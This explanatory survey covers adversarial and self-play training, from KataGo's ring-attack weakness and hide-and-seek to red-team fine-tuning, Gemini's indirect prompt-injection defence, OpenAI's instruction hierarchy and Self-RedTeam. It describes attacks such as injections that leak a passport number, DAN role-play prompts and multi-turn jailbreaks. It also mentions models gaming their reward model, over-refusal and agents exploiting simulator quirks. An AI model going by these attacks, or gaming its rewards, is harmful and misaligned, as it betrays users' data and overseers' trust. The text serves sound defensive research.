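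The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In Go, either player may pass, and the game ends when both do. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead on points under the computer rules in use. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that KataGo could pass only when passing could not change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

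Repeating the attack against the corrected program produced a different adversary, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds and captures the ring. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one step of the tree search. With that much search, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour for a single move on powerful consumer hardware.

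KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before it lost the ring. The adversary is a poor player that human amateurs can beat, so it wins by exploiting a specific blind spot. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

Self-play probably failed to remove the weakness because both sides shared it, though the experiment did not test this cause directly. A player that misjudges rings has no reason to set a trap with one, and if neither side sets the trap, training produces no evidence that the network's judgement is wrong.

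### Three defences for Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against one of the defended versions, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after much more training, along with two others. The second was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the current adversary, playing 18% of its games against it and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, with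 a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the convolutional design caused KataGo to misjudge rings, the transformer might avoid the error.

| Defence | Adversary | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | Further-trained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
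| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Further-trained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence failed against a newly trained adversary. In the attack without a ring, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevented it from recapturing. The other attacks in the table used variations on the ring. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defence against one worked poorly against the next.

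The nine rounds did provide some protection. The final version lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries from earlier rounds, and the separately trained adversary was almost useless against it at 4,096 visits. However, training that adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore protect a Go program fully, but their experiment was far from collecting that many. Because the transformer failed too, the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause of the vulnerability. They suspect self-play, since a single opponent of identical strength and reasoning may give the learner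 little reason to explore, but they do not rule out a more general weakness of deep learning.

### Hide-and-seek and the growth of skills

Many researchers use self-play to develop agents' abilities rather than to improve robustness. In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, one to three hiders and one to three seekers move around a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders earn 1 at each step if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earn the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers cannot move and neither team earns a reward. Agents get no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

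A single network controlled all the players on both teams, each acting on its own observations. At first, the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then took 10 million more games to learn to move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there.

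Baker and colleagues expected the strategies to stop changing at this point. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to get on top of a box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because a quirk of the simulator let a player push itself, and the box it was holding, without standing on the ground. Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem, although the rules and rewards stayed the same.

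The sequence depended on the training setup. Fewer strategies appeared when the walls and objects varied less, and runs with small batches of data never converged. The skills also carried over only modestly to other tasks, which tested abilities such as navigation and construction. On several tests, networks trained on hide-and-seek learned faster or reached higher scores than networks starting from scratch, but Baker and colleagues describe the differences as not drastic.

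### Language models that learn from games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether playing games could improve a language model's general reasoning. They used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) and a simple trading negotiation, rather than safety contests in which one model tries to draw harmful answers from another. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. At the end of each game, the winner received 1 and the loser −1, or both received 0 for a draw. Training took 400 steps with 128 samples each and included no mathematics problems.

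The update is REINFORCE with a separate baseline for each side of each game, because the two sides often have unequal chances. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages a reward of 0.4 and the second averages −0.4, a shared baseline of 0 would make the first player's moves more probable on average because that side has the easier task. With separate baselines, a win worth 1 gives the first player an advantage of 0.6 and the second player an advantage of 1.4. In Liu and colleagues' test without a baseline, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell.

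The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning on games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
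| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to reasoning habits that games reward. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the model's reasoning and found that, late in training, the model worked through problems case by case in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected value in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

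Learning to answer questions in a usable form could also explain much of the table. Base models often score badly because they have not learned this, and many kinds of training can teach it. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, whereas the two that had already been through later stages of training gained 2.0 and 1.4. The game results suggest something similar. On a dice game missing from the training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but after training on tic-tac-toe alone it won 97.6%, the same rate as the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model. Tic-tac-toe seems unlikely to teach much about dice, so the base model had probably been failing at something more basic, such as following the rules.

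Training collapsed against random opponents, and models trained against a fixed Gemini model gained less on the reasoning tests than models trained by self-play. At each of three points in training, the self-play model won 51 to 52% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier. The model trained against Gemini went from winning 0% of its games against it to winning 62.5%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as exploitation of a static opponent. Real improvement would also raise that win rate, so the reasoning scores are better evidence for self-play than the win rates are.

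A later comparison casts some doubt on the size of the gains. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of mathematics competition problems, and the untrained model scored 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. AMC-23 has only 40 problems, so the five-point drop amounts to two problems and is weak evidence on its own. Feng and colleagues were also testing SPIRAL as a baseline for their own method, and may have put less effort into tuning it. But their SPIRAL model scored about 71% on MATH500, which has 500 problems, and that is below the 73.4% that Liu and colleagues report for the untrained model.

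Feng and colleagues keep the three games but change the reward signal. GPT-4 rates how abstract the model's reasoning is and whether it develops over the game. The first rating scales the advantage from winning or losing, and the second adds a bonus or penalty. Part of the learning signal therefore comes from GPT-4's ratings instead of the games' rules. The training is also no longer strictly zero-sum, because both sides can earn the bonus in the same game. Feng and colleagues report 60% on AMC-23 and 76% on MATH500.

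## Fine-tuning on attacks found by red teams

KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by adding positions from it to the program's training. Language model developers do much the same when they fine-tune a model on attacks found by red teams.

In each cycle, people or other models write attacks on the current model, and a human or automatic judge marks the ones that succeed. Developers use these records to update the model's weights, then search for attacks on the updated model. With the cinema's chatbot, the first search might turn up the request for a play about a forgetful usher. Once the chatbot has learned to refuse that request, the staff need to find a different attack, and they may discover that it reveals endings when someone asks for a quiz about the film.

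### Three training signals

When developers fine-tune a model on an attack, they add a demonstration, a preference pair or a reward, because the attack alone doesn't show the model how it should respond.

A demonstration is a good response for the model to imitate. For the film review that contains a hidden request for a poem about cheese, the demonstration would be an ordinary summary of the review. Supervised fine-tuning on this summary does not directly penalize the model for writing the poem.

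A preference pair contains a good and a bad response to the same attack, here the summary and the poem. Developers can train a reward model on such pairs for RLHF, or train the language model on them directly with DPO. Programs can sometimes generate both responses. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds pairs from two text-processing instructions by running a Python implementation of each. For example, if the developer asks for capital letters and the user asks for lower case, one program can generate the preferred response and another the rejected one.

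Training with a reward does not require anyone to write a good response in advance, but the reward must depend on both doing the task and resisting the attack. If the chatbot earned 1 for any response without a poem, it could get full reward by refusing to summarise reviews. Refusing would earn 0 if the chatbot earned 1 only for a summary without a poem.

Demonstrations can help where rewards fail, because they move the weights towards a better response even when an attack succeeds in every sampled response.

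### Fixed attacks within a round

This regime is a borderline case of adversarial training. If Dₖ is the collection of attacks available in round k and L is the training loss, the procedure is roughly:

θₖ = the weights that minimise the average of L(θ, x) over the attacks x in Dₖ

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ plus new attacks that succeed against θₖ

Within a round, the attacks stay the same however the model changes, so each round is ordinary training on a fixed dataset. The method is adversarial because people or models built that dataset by choosing prompts that made the model fail.

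Over several rounds, the procedure approximates a game, because search and training alternate as they do in RARL. Keeping old attacks in the training set also resembles fictitious play, because the model learns to withstand a mixture of everything the attackers have tried. If developers train only on the newest attacks, the model may become vulnerable to earlier ones again.

The approximation is loose because the loss averages over the attacks that someone found, which may not include the most damaging one. The early projects also stopped after one to four rounds, so there is no reason to expect that they reached an equilibrium.

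### Attacks written by people

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn they saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. This gave the workers two chances per turn to catch a failure and gave the researchers a preference pair.

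Ganguli and colleagues trained a preference model, or reward model, on pairs of responses from attacks on a model with 52 billion parameters. The attacked model's only safeguard was a prompt containing examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. They also trained the preference model on comparisons of helpfulness, because a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help. They then used the preference model for RLHF and for rejection sampling, which generates 16 responses and keeps the least harmful ones without changing the language model's weights.

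They report that RLHF models became harder to attack as their size increased from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the trend appears in the preference model's scores, which RLHF had trained these models to maximise. The workers' own ratings of their success show no clear trend with size, though these are noisy, since reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. By the workers' ratings, rejection sampling was the hardest defence to beat, but its responses tended to be evasive.

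The collection also had gaps. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some saved time by filling in a template, such as a request for an insulting term that starts with a given letter and refers to a given group. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. The researchers found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, but the dataset contained no such role-play attacks.

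### Attacks written by language models

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model in place of the human attackers in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their methods ranged from prompting the attacker with a few examples to supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning version, the attacker is the policy, the prompt it writes is its action, and a classifier supplies the reward. They trained the attacker with A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm that learns its own baseline, and added a KL penalty.

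According to Ganguli and colleagues, this approach found groups of people whom the target chatbot discussed offensively, as well as leaks of private training data. It doesn't change the target's weights, so it automates only the search.

### Three rounds against an injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested whether training against repeated attacks could make failures extremely rare. Their system added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and the new sentence was not supposed to introduce an injury to any character. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected those it judged to introduce an injury. A failure was a sentence that introduced an injury but that the classifier let through.

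The researchers trained the classifier by supervised learning and attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' attacks and the researchers kept those that fooled the classifier, which added 12,514 examples. In the third, contractors wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round on all the data so far. They removed an equal number of ordinary examples each time, so the improvement could not come from having more data.

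Contractors took longer to find successful attacks on the final classifier than on the original. The average time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones that the collection had missed, rather than new ones created by training.

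On ordinary story continuations, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious examples. Adversarial training therefore did no visible harm there, and the test could hardly have shown a benefit because the original classifier missed so few examples. Both classifiers achieved these low miss rates with a very strict threshold that also rejected about a quarter of harmless examples.

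In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research, which ran the study, says it wanted a system that never produced an injurious completion, as far as anyone could tell, and concedes that it fell short. How robust the classifiers appeared depended on who was attacking them. Redwood's researchers found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched in different ways.

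### Four rounds with a model as the attacker

*MART*, a 2023 study from Meta by Ge, Zhou and colleagues, automated the whole cycle. The attacker and the target both started from LLaMA 65B, and the attacker first learned from about 1,700 human-written prompts.

In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and the target answered them. Two reward models scored every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Prompts whose answers scored low on safety became training examples for the attacker, and answers that scored high on both measures became demonstrations for the target. For example, a flat refusal to write an offensive post scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was not used. An answer that warned a user against evading taxes and then listed questions about legal savings scored 0.91 and 0.85, which was high enough to train on.

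The table gives the violation rate, which is the share of prompts that drew an unsafe response according to the safety reward model.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts similar to the starting collection | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

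In the second round, the attacker succeeded slightly more often than before, although the target had become safer on both test sets. The attacker's success rate then fell, and Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because a rate of about 10% left too little useful material for another. They suggest that further progress would need human attackers or other attack methods.

On the first set of test prompts, human raters put the violation rate at 17.2% before training and 8.0% afterwards, a drop of about 54%, whereas the reward model's figures imply a drop of 85%. The researchers had used the same reward model to select the training data, so the target may have learned partly to score well with that model. Helpfulness scores fell by 3 to 4% between the first and fourth rounds on the researchers' own test and barely changed on a public one.

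Both models learn in *MART*, but each trains on a fixed set of examples within a round. Ge and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning throughout and left reinforcement learning to future work.

### Google DeepMind's training of Gemini

By 2025, developers were also training models that use tools. A successful attack on such a model can do more than produce offensive text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injections in the data the model retrieves, such as a user's emails.

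Shi and colleagues generated varied conversations in which Gemini used tools and had access to invented private data. They then used automated attacks to produce many thousands of injected instructions that got the model to leak this data. To get good responses to the same attacks, they added a warning to the prompt against exposing private information. A separate model filtered out responses that still followed the injected instruction. The remaining responses carried out the user's original request, and the researchers used them for supervised fine-tuning. They also applied reinforcement learning, which did not need these prepared responses.

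The table compares Gemini 2.5, which had this training, with an undefended version of Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the best injected text got the model to send out a passport number. The researchers optimised the attacks against each model separately. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
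|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (natural language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but unevenly. Gemini 2.5 withstood nearly all of the random-looking attacks, while the strongest natural-language attack still succeeded almost every time on the calendar function.

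On 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested it only with these older attacks.

Shi and colleagues also argue that adversarial training need not make a model less capable, and point to Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a public leaderboard, which matched other top models. The score shows that a model can be strong after this training, but finding out whether the training made it less capable would require comparing it with the same model trained without the adversarial data. The security results have a similar limitation, since Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides adversarial training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability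 made it easier to attack in natural language, so the training may have helped more than the table indicates.

The paper explains in detail how the researchers built the demonstrations but gives much less detail about the training. It doesn't give the reward used in reinforcement learning or the share of adversarial data in Gemini's training mix.

### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

Resisting injections is easier to define when instructions are ranked by their source. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed such a ranking in 2024, called the instruction hierarchy. It now puts system messages from the model's provider first, followed by messages from the application's developer, messages from the user, and text returned by tools.

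Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let B₀ be all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source, counting from the highest priority. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the cinema's developers forbid its chatbot to reveal film endings. The chatbot should still reply in Spanish if a user asks it to, because that request is compatible with the developers' rule. But it should disregard a request for a film's ending, because no response can satisfy both the user and the developers.

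*IH-Challenge* is a dataset for training this behaviour by reinforcement learning. Each task contains a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a Python program that scores the response. In one task, the instruction forbids revealing a PIN. The tasks are deliberately simple so that a low reward indicates a failure to respect priorities, not a lack of ability. Programs score the responses because a policy can learn to exploit the errors of a language-model judge. The dataset therefore excludes ordinary jailbreaks, since no simple program can reliably decide whether an answer is harmful.

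During training, another language model, one without safety guardrails, writes the message for the slot. It proposes a message, tests it on the current defender and revises it based on the score, until it stops or runs out of attempts. The defender then writes several responses to the final message and is trained on them with a policy-gradient update. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks become harder to resist because it has to find messages that work on an improving defender.

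This is closer to a game than training on a stored collection of attacks is. It has the same structure as Mądry and colleagues' classifier training, except that the attacks come from a language model's trial and error instead of gradient steps.

In one group of tasks, refusal counts as a failure. The attacker rewrites harmless requests to look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has declared not confidential. The table shows the results when the researchers left this group out. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better, including for avoiding over-refusal.

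| Training tasks | Respecting priorities | Avoiding over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without the group that penalises refusal | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |

Without these tasks, the model became slightly more robust and considerably less useful, as the follow-or-ignore example would predict.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini on the full dataset. Its average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When given a written safety policy, it produced unsafe responses 0.7% of the time, down from 6.6%, even though none of the training tasks covered such requests directly. Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed. But its win rate in ordinary chat against the older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

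In the most demanding test, 127 paid attackers could keep revising their prompts, and they shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type they broke. They succeeded on 36.2% of their assigned tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged more attempts per task against the trained model (52, compared with 33). The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. Adding a second model to check every response lowered the success rate per task to 7.1%.

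OpenAI released the tasks and scoring programs, so other researchers can repeat much of the method. To preserve the model's other abilities, OpenAI also mixed in additional tasks, but the paper describes these only as a small set that includes tasks such as writing and tool use.

Less detail is available about Anthropic's recent training. In *GPT-Red*, a paper about OpenAI's trained attacker, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's 2025 work as an example of rewarding models for resisting malicious inputs. They list human red teams, prompted models and real attacks as the usual sources of such inputs, but do not specify which Anthropic used, how it calculated the reward, or how well the training worked.

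### Overfitting to the collected attacks

The main objection to this kind of training is that a model may learn the patterns in a collection of attacks without learning to resist attacks in general. Wallace and colleagues argue that collections are too small to prevent this and that models overfit to them quickly. Gemini's results fit the objection, since its success against old attacks was a poor guide to its performance against the strongest new one. *MART* reports a smaller example, in which suffixes from the GCG attack drew the most harmful responses in the first round but lost much of their effect after the target's first fine-tuning, probably because their odd, ungrammatical text was easy to recognise. Training on them also did little to improve the target's safety on ordinary prompts.

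Greater variety is one remedy. Ganguli and colleagues propose recruiting domain experts and combining free exploration with a checklist of known attack types. Such a checklist might have prompted someone to ask for malicious code. Shi and colleagues varied the tools, conversations and private data, then tested Gemini on tools that were not used in training. But they used the same attack algorithms for training and testing, so they did not measure protection against a different algorithm.

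Guo and colleagues instead generate new attacks against the current model throughout training. The results with paid attackers are encouraging because the attackers could adapt to the defence, but they worked on the same types of task as in training. The test therefore shows resistance to new wordings more than to new situations. The model's score on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test rose from 44% to 100%, but that test uses a fixed set of attacks, so the result is open to the same doubt as Gemini's result on old attacks. When Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate kept rising.

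Some protection can come from outside the model's weights. On the calendar function, adding the warning about private information to the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 cut the strongest attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning accounts for most of the protection, since Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone had a rate of 10.8%. Its drawback is that users sometimes want the model to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also expect that it may fail against multi-step attacks.

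Another remedy is to let the attacker learn too. Guo and colleagues trained each side against a frozen opponent, and they ask what would happen if both trained at once. They suspect this may require rewards checked by a program, because with a less reliable judge the two models could drift towards goals that have little to do with robustness.

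## Training an attacker and a defender language model together

When an attacker and a defender language model are trained together, the attacker has to find new attacks as the defender learns to resist the old ones.

Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning set up this game differently. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles in a zero-sum game. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGame, which trains two separate models in a game that is not zero-sum.

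### One iteration of Self-RedTeam

Each iteration starts with a seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and benign requests. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seeds, half of them harmful. Many of the benign ones resemble harmful requests. For example, a harmful seed might ask for a program that deletes government files, and a benign one for a program that reads public government files.

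Suppose the cinema's developers trained their chatbot this way and counted any request for a film's ending as harmful. The model first acts as the attacker. It receives the seed "How does the film end?" with instructions to disguise it, reasons privately, and writes a new prompt, such as the request for a play about a forgetful usher. The same model then acts as the defender. It sees only the new prompt, reasons privately, and writes a response.

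The judge, a 7-billion-parameter classifier called WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. These three labels determine each role's reward. The trainer then updates the shared weights with REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient algorithm that needs no value model, and applies a KL penalty.

When the seed is a harmless request, the attacker tries to make it look suspicious. It might turn "How long is the film?" into "I have to slip out before the ending, so tell me exactly when it comes." The defender should answer this, and the attacker earns reward if the defender refuses.

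The attacker rewrites half of the seed prompts, and the defender receives the other half unchanged. The defender therefore trains on equal shares of plain harmful, disguised harmful, plain benign and suspicious-looking benign prompts.

Both roles train the same weights, but towards opposite outcomes. Liu and colleagues normalise the advantages separately for each role, much as SPIRAL keeps a separate baseline for each side of a game, and report that this was particularly important. They also optionally add supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 examples written by the original model, to preserve the quality of the trained model's conversation.

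### What the rewards prevent

The harm reward gives the defender a fixed amount for a harmless response and subtracts the same amount for a harmful one. The attacker gets the opposite. This discourages harmful responses, but with this reward alone, the defender could get the highest score by refusing everything.

The refusal reward removes that easy solution. The defender gains by refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses by answering a harmful prompt or refusing a benign one. The attacker again gets the opposite reward. The table shows the defender's reward if both components have a size of 1.

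| Prompt | Response | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply that is not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Benign | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

On an equal mix of harmful and benign prompts, a defender that refuses everything averages 1, and one that tells them apart perfectly averages 2.

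Only the attacker receives the faithfulness reward, which is positive if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, harmful or benign, and negative otherwise. Without this reward, the attacker could score higher by turning benign seeds into harmful prompts, because a harmful prompt can earn it 2 and a benign one at most 0. The defender would then see fewer benign prompts and have less reason to answer anything. However, the check compares only the labels, so an attacker that replaces one harmful request with a different one still passes.

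Both roles also earn a reward for separating their private reasoning from their answer in the required format.

### How much self-play adds

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with defender-only training, which trains the model by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. The table shows attack success rates for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, meaning the share of harmful test prompts that drew a harmful response. The WildJailbreak test uses disguised requests from the same collection as the seeds. HarmBench supplies attacks that other researchers generated against a range of models, and DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts are instructions to play a character without rules.

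| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% |
| Defender-only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Defender-only plus fine-tuning | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-play plus fine-tuning | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% |

With the auxiliary fine-tuning, self-play lowered the rate by 13 percentage points more than defender-only training did on WildJailbreak and by 2 points more on HarmBench. The two methods did equally well on DAN. On the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and on Llama 3.1 8B, self-play with fine-tuning again did better than defender-only training on WildJailbreak but slightly worse on HarmBench and DAN.

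Self-play had two advantages in this comparison. The attacker's rewrites gave the self-play model 50% more training samples, and the fixed set appears to contain only plain requests, since Liu and colleagues kept WildJailbreak's disguised ones for testing. The results therefore show that practising on disguised requests helps, but a fixed collection of good jailbreaks might have provided some of the same benefit.

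Self-play without the auxiliary fine-tuning took 44–48% longer than defender-only training, roughly in line with the extra samples. With fine-tuning, the two methods took about the same time on Llama, and self-play took 15% longer on Qwen2.5-7B. Both methods took at most a few hours on four GPUs.

Protection was weakest against attacks spread over several messages. X-Teaming uses GPT-4o to plan a conversation that leads gradually to a harmful request, and a second model to carry out the plan. Liu and colleagues tested it on 50 harmful behaviours, with ten plans for each and three turns per conversation. Training reduced its success rate against Qwen2.5-14B only from 76% to 66%. The success rate of PAIR, which rewrites a single prompt, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. One likely reason for the difference is that every training game consisted of one prompt and one response.

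Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also train their attacker on conversations. The attacker starts with single prompts, then moves on to multi-turn conversations, where it sees each of the defender's replies before writing its next message. It receives a separate reward for each turn, so it can learn which message worked.

### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised version of the game. It states that a defender at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to every prompt. Let r(x, y) be the defender's reward, between −1 and 1, for giving response y to prompt x. The attacker receives −r(x, y). The theorem has four premises:

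- A refusal always earns 0.
- An unsafe response earns −1, and a safe one earns 0 or more, so a negative reward means that the response is unsafe.
- The attacker can send any prompt.
- The two policies are at a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt x₀. An attacker that always sends x₀ would keep the defender's reward at −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as any other attacker, so it must also keep the defender's reward at −1. But the defender could then earn 0 by refusing everything. At an equilibrium, neither side can gain by switching strategies, so no such prompt exists.

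### A useless defender can satisfy it

The theorem guarantees safety but not helpfulness. Suppose no response to a prompt x₁ is better than a refusal, so the highest possible reward for x₁ is 0. Suppose also that the attacker always sends x₁ and the defender refuses every possible prompt.

The defender receives 0 and cannot do better, because x₁ is the only prompt it gets and a refusal is already a best response to it. The attacker cannot do better either, because the defender would refuse any other prompt too and still receive 0. These policies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and every response is safe, as stated in the theorem. But the cinema's chatbot would also refuse harmless questions, such as a request for the opening hours.

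This equilibrium disappears if every prompt has some safe response that earns more than 0, because the defender could then gain by giving such a response to whatever prompt the attacker sends. The rewards in the training game also remove it, since a defender that refuses benign prompts would gain by answering them. This is possible because the rewards depart from the theorem's first premise by giving more for refusing a harmful prompt than for refusing a benign one.

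Another problem is that the proof assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, while language models sample their responses. Suppose the defender in the example still refuses x₁, but responds to another prompt, x₂, with an excellent answer worth 1 in 60% of cases and an unsafe one worth −1 in the other 40%. Its expected reward is 0.2 on x₂ and 0 on x₁, so the attacker would do worse by switching to x₂. The policies are still at equilibrium, even though the defender answers x₂ unsafely 40% of the time. For a defender that samples, the proof shows only that the expected reward on each prompt is not negative.

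### Do the premises hold in training?

The proof requires only that a refusal never earns a negative reward, so the reward doesn't have to be exactly 0. In Self-RedTeam, refusing a benign prompt earns the harm reward minus the refusal reward, so this requirement is met if the harm reward is at least as large as the refusal reward.

The second premise holds if the harm reward is larger than the refusal reward, because every harmful answer then gets a negative total reward and every harmless response a positive one. If the two rewards are equal, a harmful answer to a benign prompt gets 0, as in the table, and the theorem no longer rules it out.

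Even then, "unsafe" means whatever the judge labels as harmful. If WildGuard mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, the defender isn't penalized for giving it, nor is the attacker rewarded for finding the prompt that produces it. Liu and colleagues present some evidence that their gains do not depend on one judge's errors. Training Qwen2.5-7B with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, gave better results than training with WildGuard on 8 of 11 measures. Success rates for PAIR and X-Teaming also fell when other models judged the answers, although the judges could still share some errors.

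The real attacker can send only some prompts. It has to rewrite a given seed in a single turn and keep the seed's label, while the KL penalty keeps its text close to what the original model would produce. It may also be unable to find some attacks that these rules allow. If it never finds x₀, the defender can keep responding unsafely to x₀ without losing reward.

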